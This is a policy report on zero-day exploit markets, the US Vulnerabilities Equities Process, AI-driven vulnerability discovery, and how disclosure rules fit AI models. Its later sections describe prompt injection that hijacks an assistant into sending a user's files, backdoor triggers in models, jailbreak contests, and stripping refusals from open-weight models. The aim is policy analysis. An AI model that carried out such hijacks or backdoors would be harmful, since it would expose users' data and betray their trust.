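TrendAI finds that the broker Crowdfense pays 20 to 40 times as much as TrendAI's own contest. Apple's rewards are a better comparison, because a researcher with an iPhone exploit can sell it to Apple. Crowdfense's price is only 2.5 to 3.5 times Apple's basic reward, and some researchers would accept less money to see the flaw fixed.

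A flaw's price is a poor guide to the harm it can do. Crowdfense offers $100,000 for an exploit that breaks into a Cisco or Fortinet firewall, and such an exploit might give an attacker access to a whole company's network. An agency that wanted the conversations stored by an AI company might find that a firewall exploit costs much less than any attack on the model.

### Why secrecy raises the price

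Apple buys information about a flaw so that it can fix the flaw, after which the information loses most of its value to an attacker. A government that buys the same information wants to use the flaw for access for as many months as it can.

Suppose an iPhone exploit is worth $500,000 a month to an agency, and each month the agency's use of it has a one-in-12 chance of leading Apple to find and fix the flaw. The exploit will last 12 months on average, so it is worth about $6 million. If the seller also supplies a second agency that is equally likely to expose the flaw, the monthly risk roughly doubles, and the exploit is worth only about $3 million to each agency.

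Crowdfense therefore asks for "previously unreported, exclusive capabilities", according to Security Affairs. A buyer can't easily check that a seller has kept a flaw secret, so brokers often pay in instalments and stop if the maker fixes it.

Prices for phone exploits were already rising before the AI surge of 2026. Crowdfense offered $3 million for a zero-click iPhone or Android exploit in 2019, and Apple doubled its top reward from $1 million to $2 million in November 2025. Better defences are probably one reason, since Apple reports they have made working exploits harder and slower to develop.

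### How a stockpile leaks

Peter Williams, an Australian, was Trenchant's general manager. He had worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency, according to Uren (2025). Between April 2022 and August 2025, he stole at least eight exploit components from Trenchant's secure network and sold them to Operation Zero. Trenchant had meant to sell them only to the US government and select allies.

The US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* reports that Williams signed sales contracts worth up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, including payments for continuing support, and received $1.3 million. He kept dealing with the broker even after the FBI interviewed him about the thefts. He pleaded guilty in October 2025 and admitted that he had cost his employer $35 million.

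On 24 February 2026, the day of his sentencing, the United States imposed sanctions on Operation Zero and its owner. The government accused the broker's network of reselling the stolen tools, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

It is hard to judge how much damage the tools could do, because the prosecution and the defense both had an obvious motive to slant their accounts. Prosecutors said the tools would have given Russia access to millions of devices. Williams's lawyer said Williams sold only those he thought "least likely to create harm" (Zetter, in *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*).

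The contracts came to at most $500,000 per component, far below the $20 million that Operation Zero advertises. The gap is a reason to be sceptical of advertised prices, even though components are worth less than a complete chain and a thief is in a weak position to bargain.

It also exposes a gap in the NOBUS ("nobody but us") argument. Even if a government is right that no rival could find a flaw, an insider can sell it.

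Coruna, a kit of 23 iPhone exploits, spread more widely. Google first saw it in February 2025, when a surveillance company's customer was using it. By July a suspected Russian espionage group was using it against visitors to Ukrainian websites, and by December it was on fake Chinese gambling and cryptocurrency sites (Help Net Security's *Coruna*). Google called it an example of how such capabilities "proliferate" (quoted in Daring Fireball's *Google’s Threat Intelligence Group on Coruna, a Powerful iOS Exploit Kit*, 2026). Most of the flaws were years old, but the exploits still worked on phones whose owners had not updated them.

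### Should governments buy exploits?

Defenders of government buying argue that an exploit lets investigators get into one suspect's phone without making Apple weaken everyone's. They also argue that researchers will sell to somebody, so it is better if the buyer answers to courts and a legislature. Schneier writes in *Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities* that the FBI and the intelligence agencies say fixing every flaw would amount to unilateral disarmament.

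Critics reply that these purchases pay people to keep quiet while everyone else who uses the product remains at risk. Governments also bid against companies that want to buy the same flaws and fix them.

The Williams case weakens the claim that buying keeps exploits away from worse buyers, because Operation Zero got tools that a Western firm had developed for Western governments. But we can't tell from one theft how many other exploits would have gone to Russia if Western governments had stopped buying. Even an exclusive purchase protects nobody if a rival finds the same flaw independently, so the argument also depends on how often that happens.

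### Geer's proposal to buy everything

In 2014 Dan Geer, then chief information security officer of In-Q-Tel, the CIA's venture capital firm, proposed that the US government buy every vulnerability on the market and publish them all. The government would tell sellers, "Show us a competing bid, and we'll give you 10x."

In *I am the reason we cannot have nice things on the Internet*, Geer (2014) expected the high prices to attract more people to the work. Publishing the flaws would let makers fix them, which would make rivals' stockpiles useless. Some people would refuse to sell to Americans, but they would have to sell elsewhere quickly, before another researcher found the same flaw and sold it to the United States.

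The plan depends on flaws being sparse, or few enough in a product for buyers to find a large share of them. Suppose a rival secretly holds ten flaws in a product, and the United States buys and publishes 50, chosen at random. If the product has 100 flaws, the purchase will expose about five of the rival's ten. If it has 100,000, the purchase will almost certainly expose none. In practice, researchers use similar tools and look in similar places, so the overlap would be greater than chance.

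Geer thought flaws were scarce enough for the plan to work, and that it could also work if they were "merely numerous". A writer at Lawfare feared that flaws were more common than Geer believed. Geer also wondered whether machine-written software, with machine-made flaws, would change his analysis, but he couldn't yet say in which direction.

### What AI did to supply in 2026

By 2 November 2026, Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible vulnerabilities in open-source software within a year, according to the company's public count (Anthropic, 2026). Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 94%. That rate may not hold for the rest, because Anthropic prioritises the most serious findings. Much of this work is part of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for using Mythos to find and fix flaws.

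By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 97 of them, according to Openwall (2026). Those totals later rose to 5,087 reported and 629 fixed. Over that period, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and the maintainers fixed about three. Some of the reports may be false alarms, since Anthropic sent 3,225 of them without an outside check.

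Several maintainers told Anthropic in the spring that they were short of capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly, according to a passage quoted by longform.social. Human review also limits how fast Anthropic can report flaws. The security company VulnCheck calculated that only 9.8% of the findings had reached a maintainer five months into Glasswing.

Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the data "fishy" and complained that Anthropic would not release details. The company's ledger partly addresses this complaint because it contains a cryptographic hash of each listed finding, so outsiders can check that details published later match what Anthropic originally recorded. Some details are already public, including those of flaws in Linux and OpenSSL, and they show that the models find real vulnerabilities in important software.

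Google Threat Intelligence Group concluded in *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) that AI was measurably changing how fast people find and exploit flaws. Disclosures from all sources rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August (Greig 2026, in *Google*). Half of the flaws Google thought AI had probably found let an attacker run code on someone else's machine, compared with 26% of the others. Google thinks this is largely because researchers point their AI agents at critical systems.

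*AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that attackers used an average of 18 different vulnerabilities a month in 2026, up from 10.5 in 2025. Zero-days accounted for about two-fifths of this increase, rising from eight to 11 a month, and reached 22 in August.

Google attributes most of the growth to attackers exploiting flaws that makers had already disclosed. An AI model can compare the code before and after a fix to work out what was wrong. In one case, an AI agent from Hacktron AI found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups were within a week.

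In May 2026 Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed had been developed with AI. It was a script for getting past two-factor authentication in a popular administration tool. Criminals had planned to use it on a large scale, but Google found the flaw first and helped the maker fix it, according to The Next Web. The script contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score, which are typical of a language model's writing. The BeyondTrust case involved successful attacks, but the flaw was no longer a zero-day when Google saw them.

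State hackers are also using these tools. A North Korean group sent thousands of repetitive prompts to an AI model to analyse vulnerabilities and test exploits, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

The advertised prices in the table predate most of this surge, so they can't show how it affected the market. Flaws that are easy to find should become cheaper, because more people can find them and they may not stay secret for long. An agency with a powerful model of its own, as the NSA has with Mythos, may need brokers less. But prices for the hardest exploits could rise if companies use AI to remove the flaws those exploits depend on.

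### Does Geer's condition still hold?

It probably doesn't hold for software as a whole. Anthropic's models flagged nearly 38,000 possible flaws in a year, and they searched only a small part of the world's code. Buying every flaw would also be expensive. At $100,000 each, ten times Crowdfense's lowest price for an exclusive exploit, the flaws disclosed in August alone would have cost about $1.1 billion.

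The condition could still hold for a few well-defended products. iPhone zero-click chains sell for millions of dollars, which suggests they are hard to find. A government that wanted to try Geer's plan could start by buying only exploits for the most popular phones and browsers.

A large number of discovered flaws doesn't show whether flaws are "dense" or "merely numerous", because the number depends on how much code the models searched. A better test would be to search the same program repeatedly with improving models. If each search found fewer new flaws, even though the maintainers kept adding code, the flaws would be running out. AI also writes much of that new code, as Geer anticipated, so it may be adding flaws as well as finding them.

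Slow repairs are a more immediate problem for the plan. Geer wanted the government to publish each flaw so that makers would fix it. If the government had published the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic reported, attackers would have learned of thousands that were still unfixed. Glasswing keeps the useful part of Geer's idea by reporting flaws privately first and normally allowing 90 days for a fix before publication. The government could probably do more good by paying people to write and install fixes than by outbidding Crowdfense.

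### Is there a market for flaws in AI systems?

Conventional flaws in AI products fit easily into the existing market. Google counted more than 1,500 AI-related vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026, including 782 in software that coordinates AI agents and 212 in the programs that run models for users. Attackers had exploited only a handful, and Google had not seen anyone use a zero-day against AI infrastructure. According to TrendAI, AI products were among the targets at Pwn2Own's May 2026 contest in Berlin.

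Flaws in a model's behaviour fit less well into bug bounty programmes. When OpenAI opened its programme in 2023, it excluded jailbreaks because they were not separate bugs it could fix directly. The company has since raised its top reward from $20,000 to $100,000 and widened the programme to include some misuse of AI, according to GReverse's *OpenAI's New Safety Program* (2026). Adobe also invites reports of prompt injection and of AI tools leaking data.

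Anthropic paid for jailbreaks directly in a public contest in February 2025. Participants tried to make a specially protected model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Four people succeeded, and Anthropic paid them $55,000 in total, less than 3% of Apple's basic reward for one iPhone exploit chain.

The Crowdfense prices that TrendAI compiled cover phones, browsers, servers and routers, but not AI models. This omission is weak evidence about demand, because brokers can also make private offers.

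A jailbreak is hard to price because the buyer can't tell how long it will last. Anyone with an account can look for the same trick, and many people do. The AI company can see every use on its own servers, whereas an iPhone exploit runs on the victim's phone. The company can then change the model or its filters without announcing a fix. If the jailbreak fails the next day, the buyer may not know whether the company has blocked it or the model happened to refuse. In the earlier calculation, a 50% chance of failing each month would cut the average life from 12 months to two.

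Some jailbreaks work on several companies' models. These are more useful to an attacker, but more companies have a chance to notice them. Rewarding their discovery is also complicated, because a company that pays for it may be helping its competitors for free. Even when a jailbreak affects only one company, researchers and staff may disagree about whether a report is new or how serious it is. huntr's *Stop Writing Reports, Start Breaking AI* describes one solution, in which software checks whether a prompt has made a test system do something forbidden, and pays if it has.

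Buyers also have cheap alternatives to buying a jailbreak. Google reported that an alleged Chinese group got Gemini to research router flaws by telling it to act as an expert. An agency can also download an open-weight model and train away its refusals. It should therefore pay for a jailbreak only if the closed model is much more capable than the models it can already use.

A method for hijacking other people's AI agents could be worth much more, because it would give the buyer access to a target's files and email. The trigger for a backdoor in a popular model could also be worth much more, because outsiders would be unlikely to rediscover a good one. An employee who had planted a backdoor could sell its trigger, much as Williams sold his employer's exploits.

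## Should governments disclose the flaws they find or keep them?

Governments should usually disclose the flaws they find, and AI is strengthening the case for doing so. Keeping a flaw makes sense only while rivals are unlikely to find or steal it, and AI models let far more people search for the same flaws. A few flaws may still be rare enough, and useful enough against foreign governments, to be worth keeping for a while. The American rules for this decision date from 2017 and fit flaws in AI models poorly.

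### How the US process works

The US government created the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) in 2010 but kept it secret until 2014. That year Bloomberg reported that the NSA had known about Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library, for at least two years and had exploited it. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence denied this and revealed the process as evidence that the government leaned towards disclosure. But agencies had not followed the process properly between 2010 and 2013. Michael Daniel, President Obama's former cybersecurity adviser, explains in Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* that the NSA alone had been reviewing the flaws it found.

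Under the current U.S. charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), the government discloses a flaw unless it has a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. The White House published the charter after a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked a collection of NSA exploits. The leak had added to demands for openness, according to Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017).

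An agency must submit any flaw it learns of that is newly discovered and not publicly known. The agency describes the flaw and the affected products, and recommends whether to disclose the flaw or keep it secret. The NSA runs the secretariat, which has one business day to notify the other agencies. They then have five business days to respond. If the agencies can't agree, the question goes to the Equities Review Board.

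The board's members come from the departments of Defense, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Treasury, Energy and Commerce, and from the CIA, ODNI and the White House budget office. The NSA and US Cyber Command take part through the Defense Department, and the FBI through Justice. The board votes if it can't reach a consensus, and an agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council. Nobody on the board represents software companies or their customers.

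The members weigh four kinds of interest. The first is defence, which covers how widely people use the product, how likely an adversary is to find the flaw, how much harm it could do, and whether users would install a fix. The others are the flaw's value for spying, policing and military operations; the damage to relations with industry if the government's knowledge of the flaw came out; and the effect on foreign partners. The charter doesn't assign weights to them. Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist, doubts that the government can estimate the risk well, because Microsoft itself often can't tell who has built its code into medical devices or bank machines.

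If the board decides to disclose a flaw, the agency normally tells the maker within seven business days. The board reviews a decision to keep a flaw every year, or within one business day if an agency learns that criminals or a foreign government are exploiting it. The board can also choose something in between, such as limiting how agencies use the flaw or warning only selected organisations.

Agencies don't have to submit a flaw to the board if they bought it under a nondisclosure agreement or received it from a foreign government under a similar arrangement, though they must report how many flaws they have left out. The exemption for purchases is worrying because it covers the flaws that somebody else is most likely to have. As Zero Day explains, a seller needs a nondisclosure agreement when it wants to sell the same flaw to other customers.

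### The public numbers

In 2015 the NSA said it had historically disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review and affected products made or used in the United States. Makers had already fixed some of the others, and the agency had kept the rest secret for national security reasons.

The percentage is hard to interpret without a total, since 9% could mean five flaws or 500. It also doesn't show when flaws were disclosed, so a flaw that the NSA exploited for five years and then reported counts as disclosed. It excludes flaws exempt from review, and it counts a minor bug the same as a flaw that gives access to every Windows computer.

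In January 2025, Senator Ron Wyden published a one-page ODNI report with the first count of these disclosures. The government disclosed 39 zero-days in 2023, including ten that the board had voted in an earlier year to keep for possible use.

ODNI didn't reveal how many flaws the board had reviewed or kept, how long it had held the ten, or why it changed its mind about them. The law also requires ODNI to report how many disclosed flaws the makers fixed, but ODNI said the intelligence agencies don't collect that information. ODNI should have published similar reports for every year since 2018, but only the 2023 report was available when Zero Day wrote about it.

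There is no good reason to assume that the 91% figure applied to 2023. If it did, the 39 disclosures would mean that the board kept only about four new flaws that year. A small number is plausible, though. Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, estimated in 2016 that the government's whole stockpile was in the dozens.

Kenway and Garcia (2021) argued in *To Patch or Not to Patch* that the process lacked accountability and public trust. According to the US Army War College's journal, War Room (2026), critics have asked for shorter retention, more frequent reviews and members from the private sector. A Wyden aide pointed out that the public doesn't know how often agencies with offensive missions outvote defensive ones. Congress has written only the reporting requirement into law, so a president can change the rest. Healey thought the Trump administration might reverse the default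 and keep flaws unless there was a reason to disclose them.

The US government sometimes discloses a valuable flaw. In January 2020 the NSA announced that it had reported a critical weakness in the cryptography of Windows 10 to Microsoft. Loomis and Scott (2021) explain in *A role for the vulnerabilities equities process in securing software supply chains* that an attacker could have used it to read encrypted web traffic or pass off malware as genuine Microsoft code.

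### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for a flaw in the software that Windows computers use to share files over a network. It let an attacker run code on another computer without the user clicking anything, so a malicious program could use it to spread by itself. The *Washington Post* reported in 2017 that the NSA had used it for more than five years. Former employees told the newspaper that it produced a lot of intelligence and that officials had discussed whether it was too dangerous to keep.

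The NSA warned Microsoft after learning that somebody had stolen the EternalBlue exploit. Microsoft released a fix on 14 March 2017, and the Shadow Brokers published the exploit a month later. On 12 May, malware called WannaCry used it to infect more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. English hospitals cancelled around 19,000 appointments. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea.

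In June, Russian military hackers used EternalBlue and other methods to spread NotPetya, which destroyed data on computers in Ukraine and then around the world. Buchanan, who wrote *Nobody But Us*, says in ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power* that the damage was probably more than $10 billion.

WannaCry's victims had not installed a fix that had been available for 59 days, as a defender of the NSA could point out. If the agency had told Microsoft about the flaw in 2012, however, users would have had about five years to install the fix, and most computers sold in that time would have come with it. North Korea and Russia also got a working exploit without having to develop one.

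The Shadow Brokers obtained EternalBlue from the NSA, so the case does not show that rivals will find whatever flaws an agency keeps, though it is sometimes cited as evidence of this. An exploit can also leak when an agency uses it. Symantec, a security company, reported in 2019 that a Chinese group had used versions of other NSA tools before the Shadow Brokers published anything. Symantec thought the group might have copied them from an NSA attack on the group's systems.

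### How likely is somebody else to find the same flaw?

The rediscovery rate, r, is the yearly chance that someone else independently finds a given flaw. If the rate stays constant, the chance that nobody else finds it within three years is (1 − r)³, so the chance that someone does is 1 − (1 − r)³.

| Yearly rediscovery rate | Chance that someone finds a given flaw within three years | Chance that someone finds at least one of ten flaws within a year |
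|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 16% | 44% |
| 20% | 49% | 89% |
| 60% (hypothetical) | 94% | More than 99.9% |

The last column, which assumes that discoveries are independent, matters because an agency keeps a stockpile and a single bad loss can be very damaging. Rediscovery doesn't always cause harm, though. If an honest researcher finds the flaw and reports it, the agency loses its access but the public is safer.

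The 5.7% comes from a 2017 study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart at RAND. They obtained data on more than 200 zero-day exploits from a private group whose customers probably included governments, and checked how many of the underlying flaws had become public. The flaws went an average of 6.9 years before becoming public. The study couldn't count flaws that a rival had also found and kept secret, so the true rate was probably higher.

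In the same year, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied more than 4,300 flaws, mostly in web browsers, Android and OpenSSL. They estimated that two or more people separately reported 15% to 20% of them within a year. This probably overstates the rate for an agency's best exploits, because the sample consists of bugs that researchers reported in popular products, where rewards encourage many people to search in similar ways. RAND's sample contained flaws that skilled specialists had chosen because they were useful for attacks.

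Before AI, the rate for a typical government zero-day was therefore probably between these estimates. It must also vary widely between flaws, so the board shouldn't apply one average to all of them.

The evidence that AI has raised the rate is strong but indirect. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that people had published more than 100,000 vulnerabilities in 2026 by 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. If people find twice as many flaws a year from the same pool, the chance that they find any particular one roughly doubles. An annual rate of 5.7% would become 11.4%, raising the three-year risk from 16% to 30%. A starting rate of 20% would become 40%, raising the three-year risk from 49% to 78%.

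That calculation could be wrong in either direction. Much of the increase may be in neglected open-source code that agencies never cared about, and new AI-written code adds more flaws. But two people who run the same model on the same program will probably find many of the same flaws. The NSA reportedly looked for flaws in Microsoft's products with Mythos, the Anthropic model that Microsoft uses to search its own code. In April 2026 alone, Microsoft's searches turned up 90 critical and 141 important flaws in its SharePoint collaboration software, according to a ProPublica story republished by Techdirt. An agency relying on a secret SharePoint flaw would have had good reason to worry that Microsoft had found it.

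Filippo Valsorda, who once led the Go language's security team, thinks secrecy has already lost much of its value. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026), he argues that attackers can use their own AI models to find a flaw instead of waiting for someone to publish it. He seems right about flaws that widely available models can find, but probably not yet about those that are hardest to find.

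A higher rediscovery rate would also make the VEP's annual reviews too infrequent. At 5.7% a year, a flaw has a 5.7% chance of being rediscovered between reviews. To keep the risk that low, the board would have to meet about every three months if the rate were 20%, and about every three weeks if it were 60%.

Theft adds to the risk that an agency will lose exclusive knowledge of a flaw. At RAND's rediscovery rate, that risk is 16% over three years. If the flaw also had a 10% chance of leaking each year, the risk would be 39%. Nobody knows the real chance of a leak, but the Shadow Brokers leak and the case of Peter Williams, who sold his employer's exploits to a Russian broker, show that it is not negligible.

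### Moving beyond the VEP

Healey and Daniel (2026), in *After the Flood*, argue that the United States must change how it keeps flaws for offensive operations because AI will soon find vulnerabilities in large numbers. Their view is more credible because Daniel oversaw that process in the Obama White House. They also point out that the NSA's own hackers considered some flaws so dangerous that they wanted to tell the software's maker.

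The number of flaws alone would be a problem for the present system. Officials from many agencies review each flaw individually, which is manageable for a few dozen a year, but an agency that uses AI could find thousands. It could then overwhelm the review board, or submit only the flaws it had already decided to use. One alternative would be to disclose most AI-found flaws automatically and make an agency argue for each exception.

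In 2016 Matt Tait and Dave Aitel, two former intelligence employees, argued that the VEP put the United States at a disadvantage because its adversaries don't hold themselves to the same standard. Fortune (2016) reported that they called proposals to review every flaw and disclose it quickly a "mindbogglingly terrible idea". Just Security's *The Vulnerability Equities Process Should Consider More than Intelligence Community Needs* replied that the process exists to weigh intelligence against other interests, such as the security of everyone who uses the product.

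Competition with China makes the objection to disclosure more serious. *Crash exploit and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025) found that zero-day exploitation was becoming harder and more expensive, and that China's domestic supply of hacking talent was much larger than America's. An agency that gives up a rare exploit may therefore struggle to replace it. The objection is weaker for ordinary flaws, which are now so plentiful that an agency can disclose one and find another the next week. Agencies could reasonably keep a few very rare flaws and disclose the rest.

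Disclosure also requires someone to write and install a fix. Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon cyber official, told ChinaTalk that the process is disappointing when the government warns a company and the company doesn't hurry. But hurrying can cause problems too. Hendrix and Faler take the November 2026 outages at Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the US aviation regulator and the NSA as a sign that rushed patches were breaking things. That risk is a reason to tell makers about the most dangerous flaws first. It does little to justify keeping those flaws secret, since they are the ones attackers would most like to find.

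The problem extends beyond the United States. An article summarised in Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes AI-assisted vulnerability discovery in both the United States and China, and calls for coordinating disclosure nationally and internationally.

### Gold Eagle

Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse that Executive Order 14409 created, began work in mid-July 2026. The Treasury runs it with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA. Companies and open-source projects can use VINCE, a platform run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, to report flaws that AI has found. Government and industry engineers then confirm the flaws are real, remove duplicates, decide which are most urgent and help fix them.

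Cybersecurity Dive interviewed experts a month after the launch. Moussouris thought that a well-run clearinghouse could be valuable but that the institute's coordination centre lacked the money and analysts for a programme this size. Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the AI coding security firm Corridor, thought the clearinghouse was unnecessary because private companies were already coordinating well and Congress had given the government's part of the job to CISA. Several of the experts questioned the choice of the Treasury, which has little experience of handling vulnerabilities.

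Moussouris also called a central store of unfixed flaws "a juicy target for adversaries". A breach could be worse than the Shadow Brokers leak, because the intruder would get flaws found by others as well as those found by the government. At the clearinghouse's launch, a White House official told reporters that administrators were designing a way to share the flaws without leaks, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

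It is unclear what the NSA may do with the reports. The order, as printed in the Federal Register, requires the Treasury to consult the NSA's director in setting up the clearinghouse, but it doesn't specify whether the NSA can see individual reports. It also doesn't forbid the agency to exploit a flaw while the maker works on a fix.

The VEP may not fill this gap. It covers only flaws that are not publicly known, and its charter counts a flaw as publicly known once the maker is aware of it. So if Microsoft reported a flaw in its own software to Gold Eagle, the NSA might not have to ask the board before using it. If an AI company reported a flaw that Microsoft didn't yet know about, the charter would seem to apply. No public evidence shows that the NSA has exploited anything from the clearinghouse, but a clear ban on doing so would have little downside and would give companies a reason to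 trust the clearinghouse.

Companies have other reasons to hesitate. Gold Eagle depends on a 2015 law that protects them from some lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats. The law was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it. The law firm Wiley, in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), advised participants to check whether the law covered their activities. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, considered legal protection essential, but the Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) calls the legal obstacles a myth and argues that companies stay away because government clearinghouses don't provide useful information in time. The government has also left it unclear which companies take part, as Paul Hastings' *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI-Driven Cybersecurity Vulnerability Clearinghouse* notes.

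### Private companies face similar choices

Anthropic decides who may use Mythos to look for flaws, which reports to send first, and when to publish the details. Buchanan, who advises the company, describes its Project Glasswing as one of the first attempts by a private company to run its own vulnerabilities equities process. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic doesn't run spying operations and so has less reason to keep a flaw secret, although it does supply an agency that might. Anthropic also publishes how many flaws it has reported and how many the maintainers have fixed, which is more than the US government discloses.

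However, no public body reviews Anthropic's choices. A company would have a conflict of interest if it found a serious flaw in a competitor's product, or in software that one of its government customers wanted to exploit.

Other companies are changing their disclosure rules. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes OpenAI's five-stage plan for flaws that its models find, under which the software's maintainers decide who learns about a flaw first. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for zero-days, has long given makers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. The team will cut this to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028, according to *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* (Arghire, 2026). Shorter deadlines make sense if attackers are likely to find the flaw soon anyway, but they will be hard on volunteers who already can't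 keep up.

### Britain, China and the European Union

Britain's process resembles the American one but takes place mostly inside GCHQ. A panel of technical experts considers each flaw, and a board that includes members from other departments considers those the panel wants to keep. The head of the NCSC chairs a committee that handles the hardest cases and can refer them to GCHQ's director or the foreign secretary. GCHQ reviews each retained flaw at least once a year. An independent commissioner, a senior judge, oversees the process, whereas the American process has no equivalent outside supervisor. Like the United States, Britain exempts some flaws from the process, including some that its foreign partners have shared.

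Most governments have published nothing similar. Charlet, Romanosky and Thompson warned in *Lawfare* in 2017 that many countries were probably keeping and exploiting zero-days without any such process.

Since September 2021, China has required companies that make network products to report flaws in them to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning of them. The rules also restrict publishing a flaw before a fix exists and sending unpublished details abroad to anyone except the maker. In December 2021, the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud after one of its engineers found Log4Shell, one of the most serious flaws in years, and reported it first to the software's American maintainers.

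The rule could help defenders, since the ministry can warn Chinese companies early. It could also supply Chinese intelligence with flaws that have no fix yet, known as zero-days. Researchers at the Atlantic Council found in 2023 that the ministry shared reports with a body belonging to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. Microsoft said in 2022 that the rule had probably contributed to Chinese hackers' growing use of zero-days. These findings are good evidence that spies can get the reports, but weaker evidence of how often they use them.

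Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report flaws to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, but only if somebody is actively exploiting them. Manufacturers must send a warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, a fuller report within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

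| Rules | Who must report | Which flaws | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, VEP | Government agencies | New flaws they learn of, with exemptions | Other agencies, then the maker if the board agrees | Normally seven business days after the decision |
| Britain | GCHQ | Flaws it decides not to keep | The maker | None published |
| China | Makers of network products | Flaws in their own products | Industry ministry | 48 hours |
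| European Union | Makers of digital products | Flaws that someone is exploiting | National response team and ENISA | 24 hours for the first warning |

The European rule gives a government less to exploit than the Chinese one, because attackers are already using each reported flaw and the maker has a reason to fix it quickly. It doesn't eliminate the risk. In 2023 dozens of security experts warned in an open letter that governments could misuse the reports for spying, and that a collection of unfixed flaws would attract hackers. The European rule also doesn't require European intelligence agencies to disclose the flaws they find.

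### Do these rules fit flaws in AI models?

The existing disclosure rules fit the ordinary software around an AI model fairly well. In August 2026, *Policy Pulse* described flaws in Ray and MLflow, which developers use to build and run AI systems. These flaws were on the US government's list of flaws that attackers are exploiting. A software maker can fix such a flaw in the usual way, and an agency that finds a new one should submit it to the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP).

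Flaws in a model's behaviour are harder to classify. The VEP charter defines a vulnerability as an exploitable weakness in an information system or its components, which could include a model. But it excludes some kinds of misuse of a product's available features and anything the maker already knows about.

Suppose the NSA finds a sentence that, when hidden in an email, almost always makes a popular AI assistant send its user's files to a stranger. The developer knows that hidden instructions can hijack its assistant, but doesn't know this sentence. Such a new and unusually reliable attack should count as a new vulnerability, because the developer can't block or study it without seeing it. An official who wanted to keep it secret could still argue that the developer already knows about the weakness, or that the assistant is only using its normal ability to send email. The agency that finds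 the flaw makes the first decision about whether to submit it, so unclear wording favours secrecy.

The executive order doesn't settle the matter for flaws that officials find while testing unreleased models. China's 48-hour rule might cover a Chinese chatbot if the authorities treat it as a network product. The European rule probably covers a chatbot's phone app and the servers it needs, but it's less clear whether it covers a model that people download on its own.

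To disclose a flaw in a chatbot that runs on its developer's servers, an agency only has to tell the developer. If an attack works on several companies' models, the agency has to tell all of them, which raises the risk of a leak. For an open-weight model, the agency would also need to warn the companies that host their own copies, because the developer can't fix those.

A backdoor creates a different problem, because the developer may have planted it. The VEP's usual step is to notify the maker, but if American officials found a backdoor in a foreign company's model, telling the company first could warn the saboteur. They would do better to warn the model's users, and perhaps the sites that distribute it, before contacting the developer.

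Disclosure can help even when no complete fix exists. A developer that learns of an attack can filter its known versions, search its logs for earlier victims and include examples in the next round of training. Customers can stop their AI assistants from sending email without approval, which also limits the damage from undiscovered attacks. If a backdoor's trigger is a fixed phrase, a company that hosts the model can block the phrase immediately.

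Publishing the exact attack on an AI model is riskier than publishing a conventional software flaw. Once a browser's maker releases a fix, the danger falls as people install it. An AI model might stay vulnerable to small variations of a published attack until its developer trains a better model. So an agency should usually give the full details to developers in private, and tell the public only what people need to protect themselves.

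The rediscovery calculation depends on the type of model flaw. A jailbreak that thousands of people are looking for may have a higher monthly rediscovery rate than RAND's yearly one, so an agency gains little by keeping it. A well-designed backdoor trigger might have a rate close to zero. An agency would be most tempted to keep such a flaw, and users would have almost no chance of finding it themselves. Rediscovery alone is therefore a poor test, and the board should also ask how many people depend on the model, what the backdoor could do to them, and whether whoever planted it is likely to use it.

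Annual reviews are also too slow when developers replace their models every few months. The board could instead review a retained flaw each time the developer releases a new version, and test whether the flaw still works.

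## What has been alleged about AI products, and why is it hard to verify?

American and Chinese officials have accused AI companies of hiding backdoors in chips, releasing dangerously insecure models and keeping the power to sabotage a customer's systems. In the best-known cases, no accuser has published proof that a company planted a flaw on purpose. Some of the products do have the alleged weakness or could easily acquire it, but showing that somebody put it there deliberately or has exploited it is much harder than showing that it exists.

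### China and Nvidia's H20 chip

Nvidia designed the H20, an AI chip, to stay within US limits on exports to China. In July 2025 the Trump administration let the company resume selling it there. About two weeks later, on 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain the chip's "backdoor safety risks", according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*.

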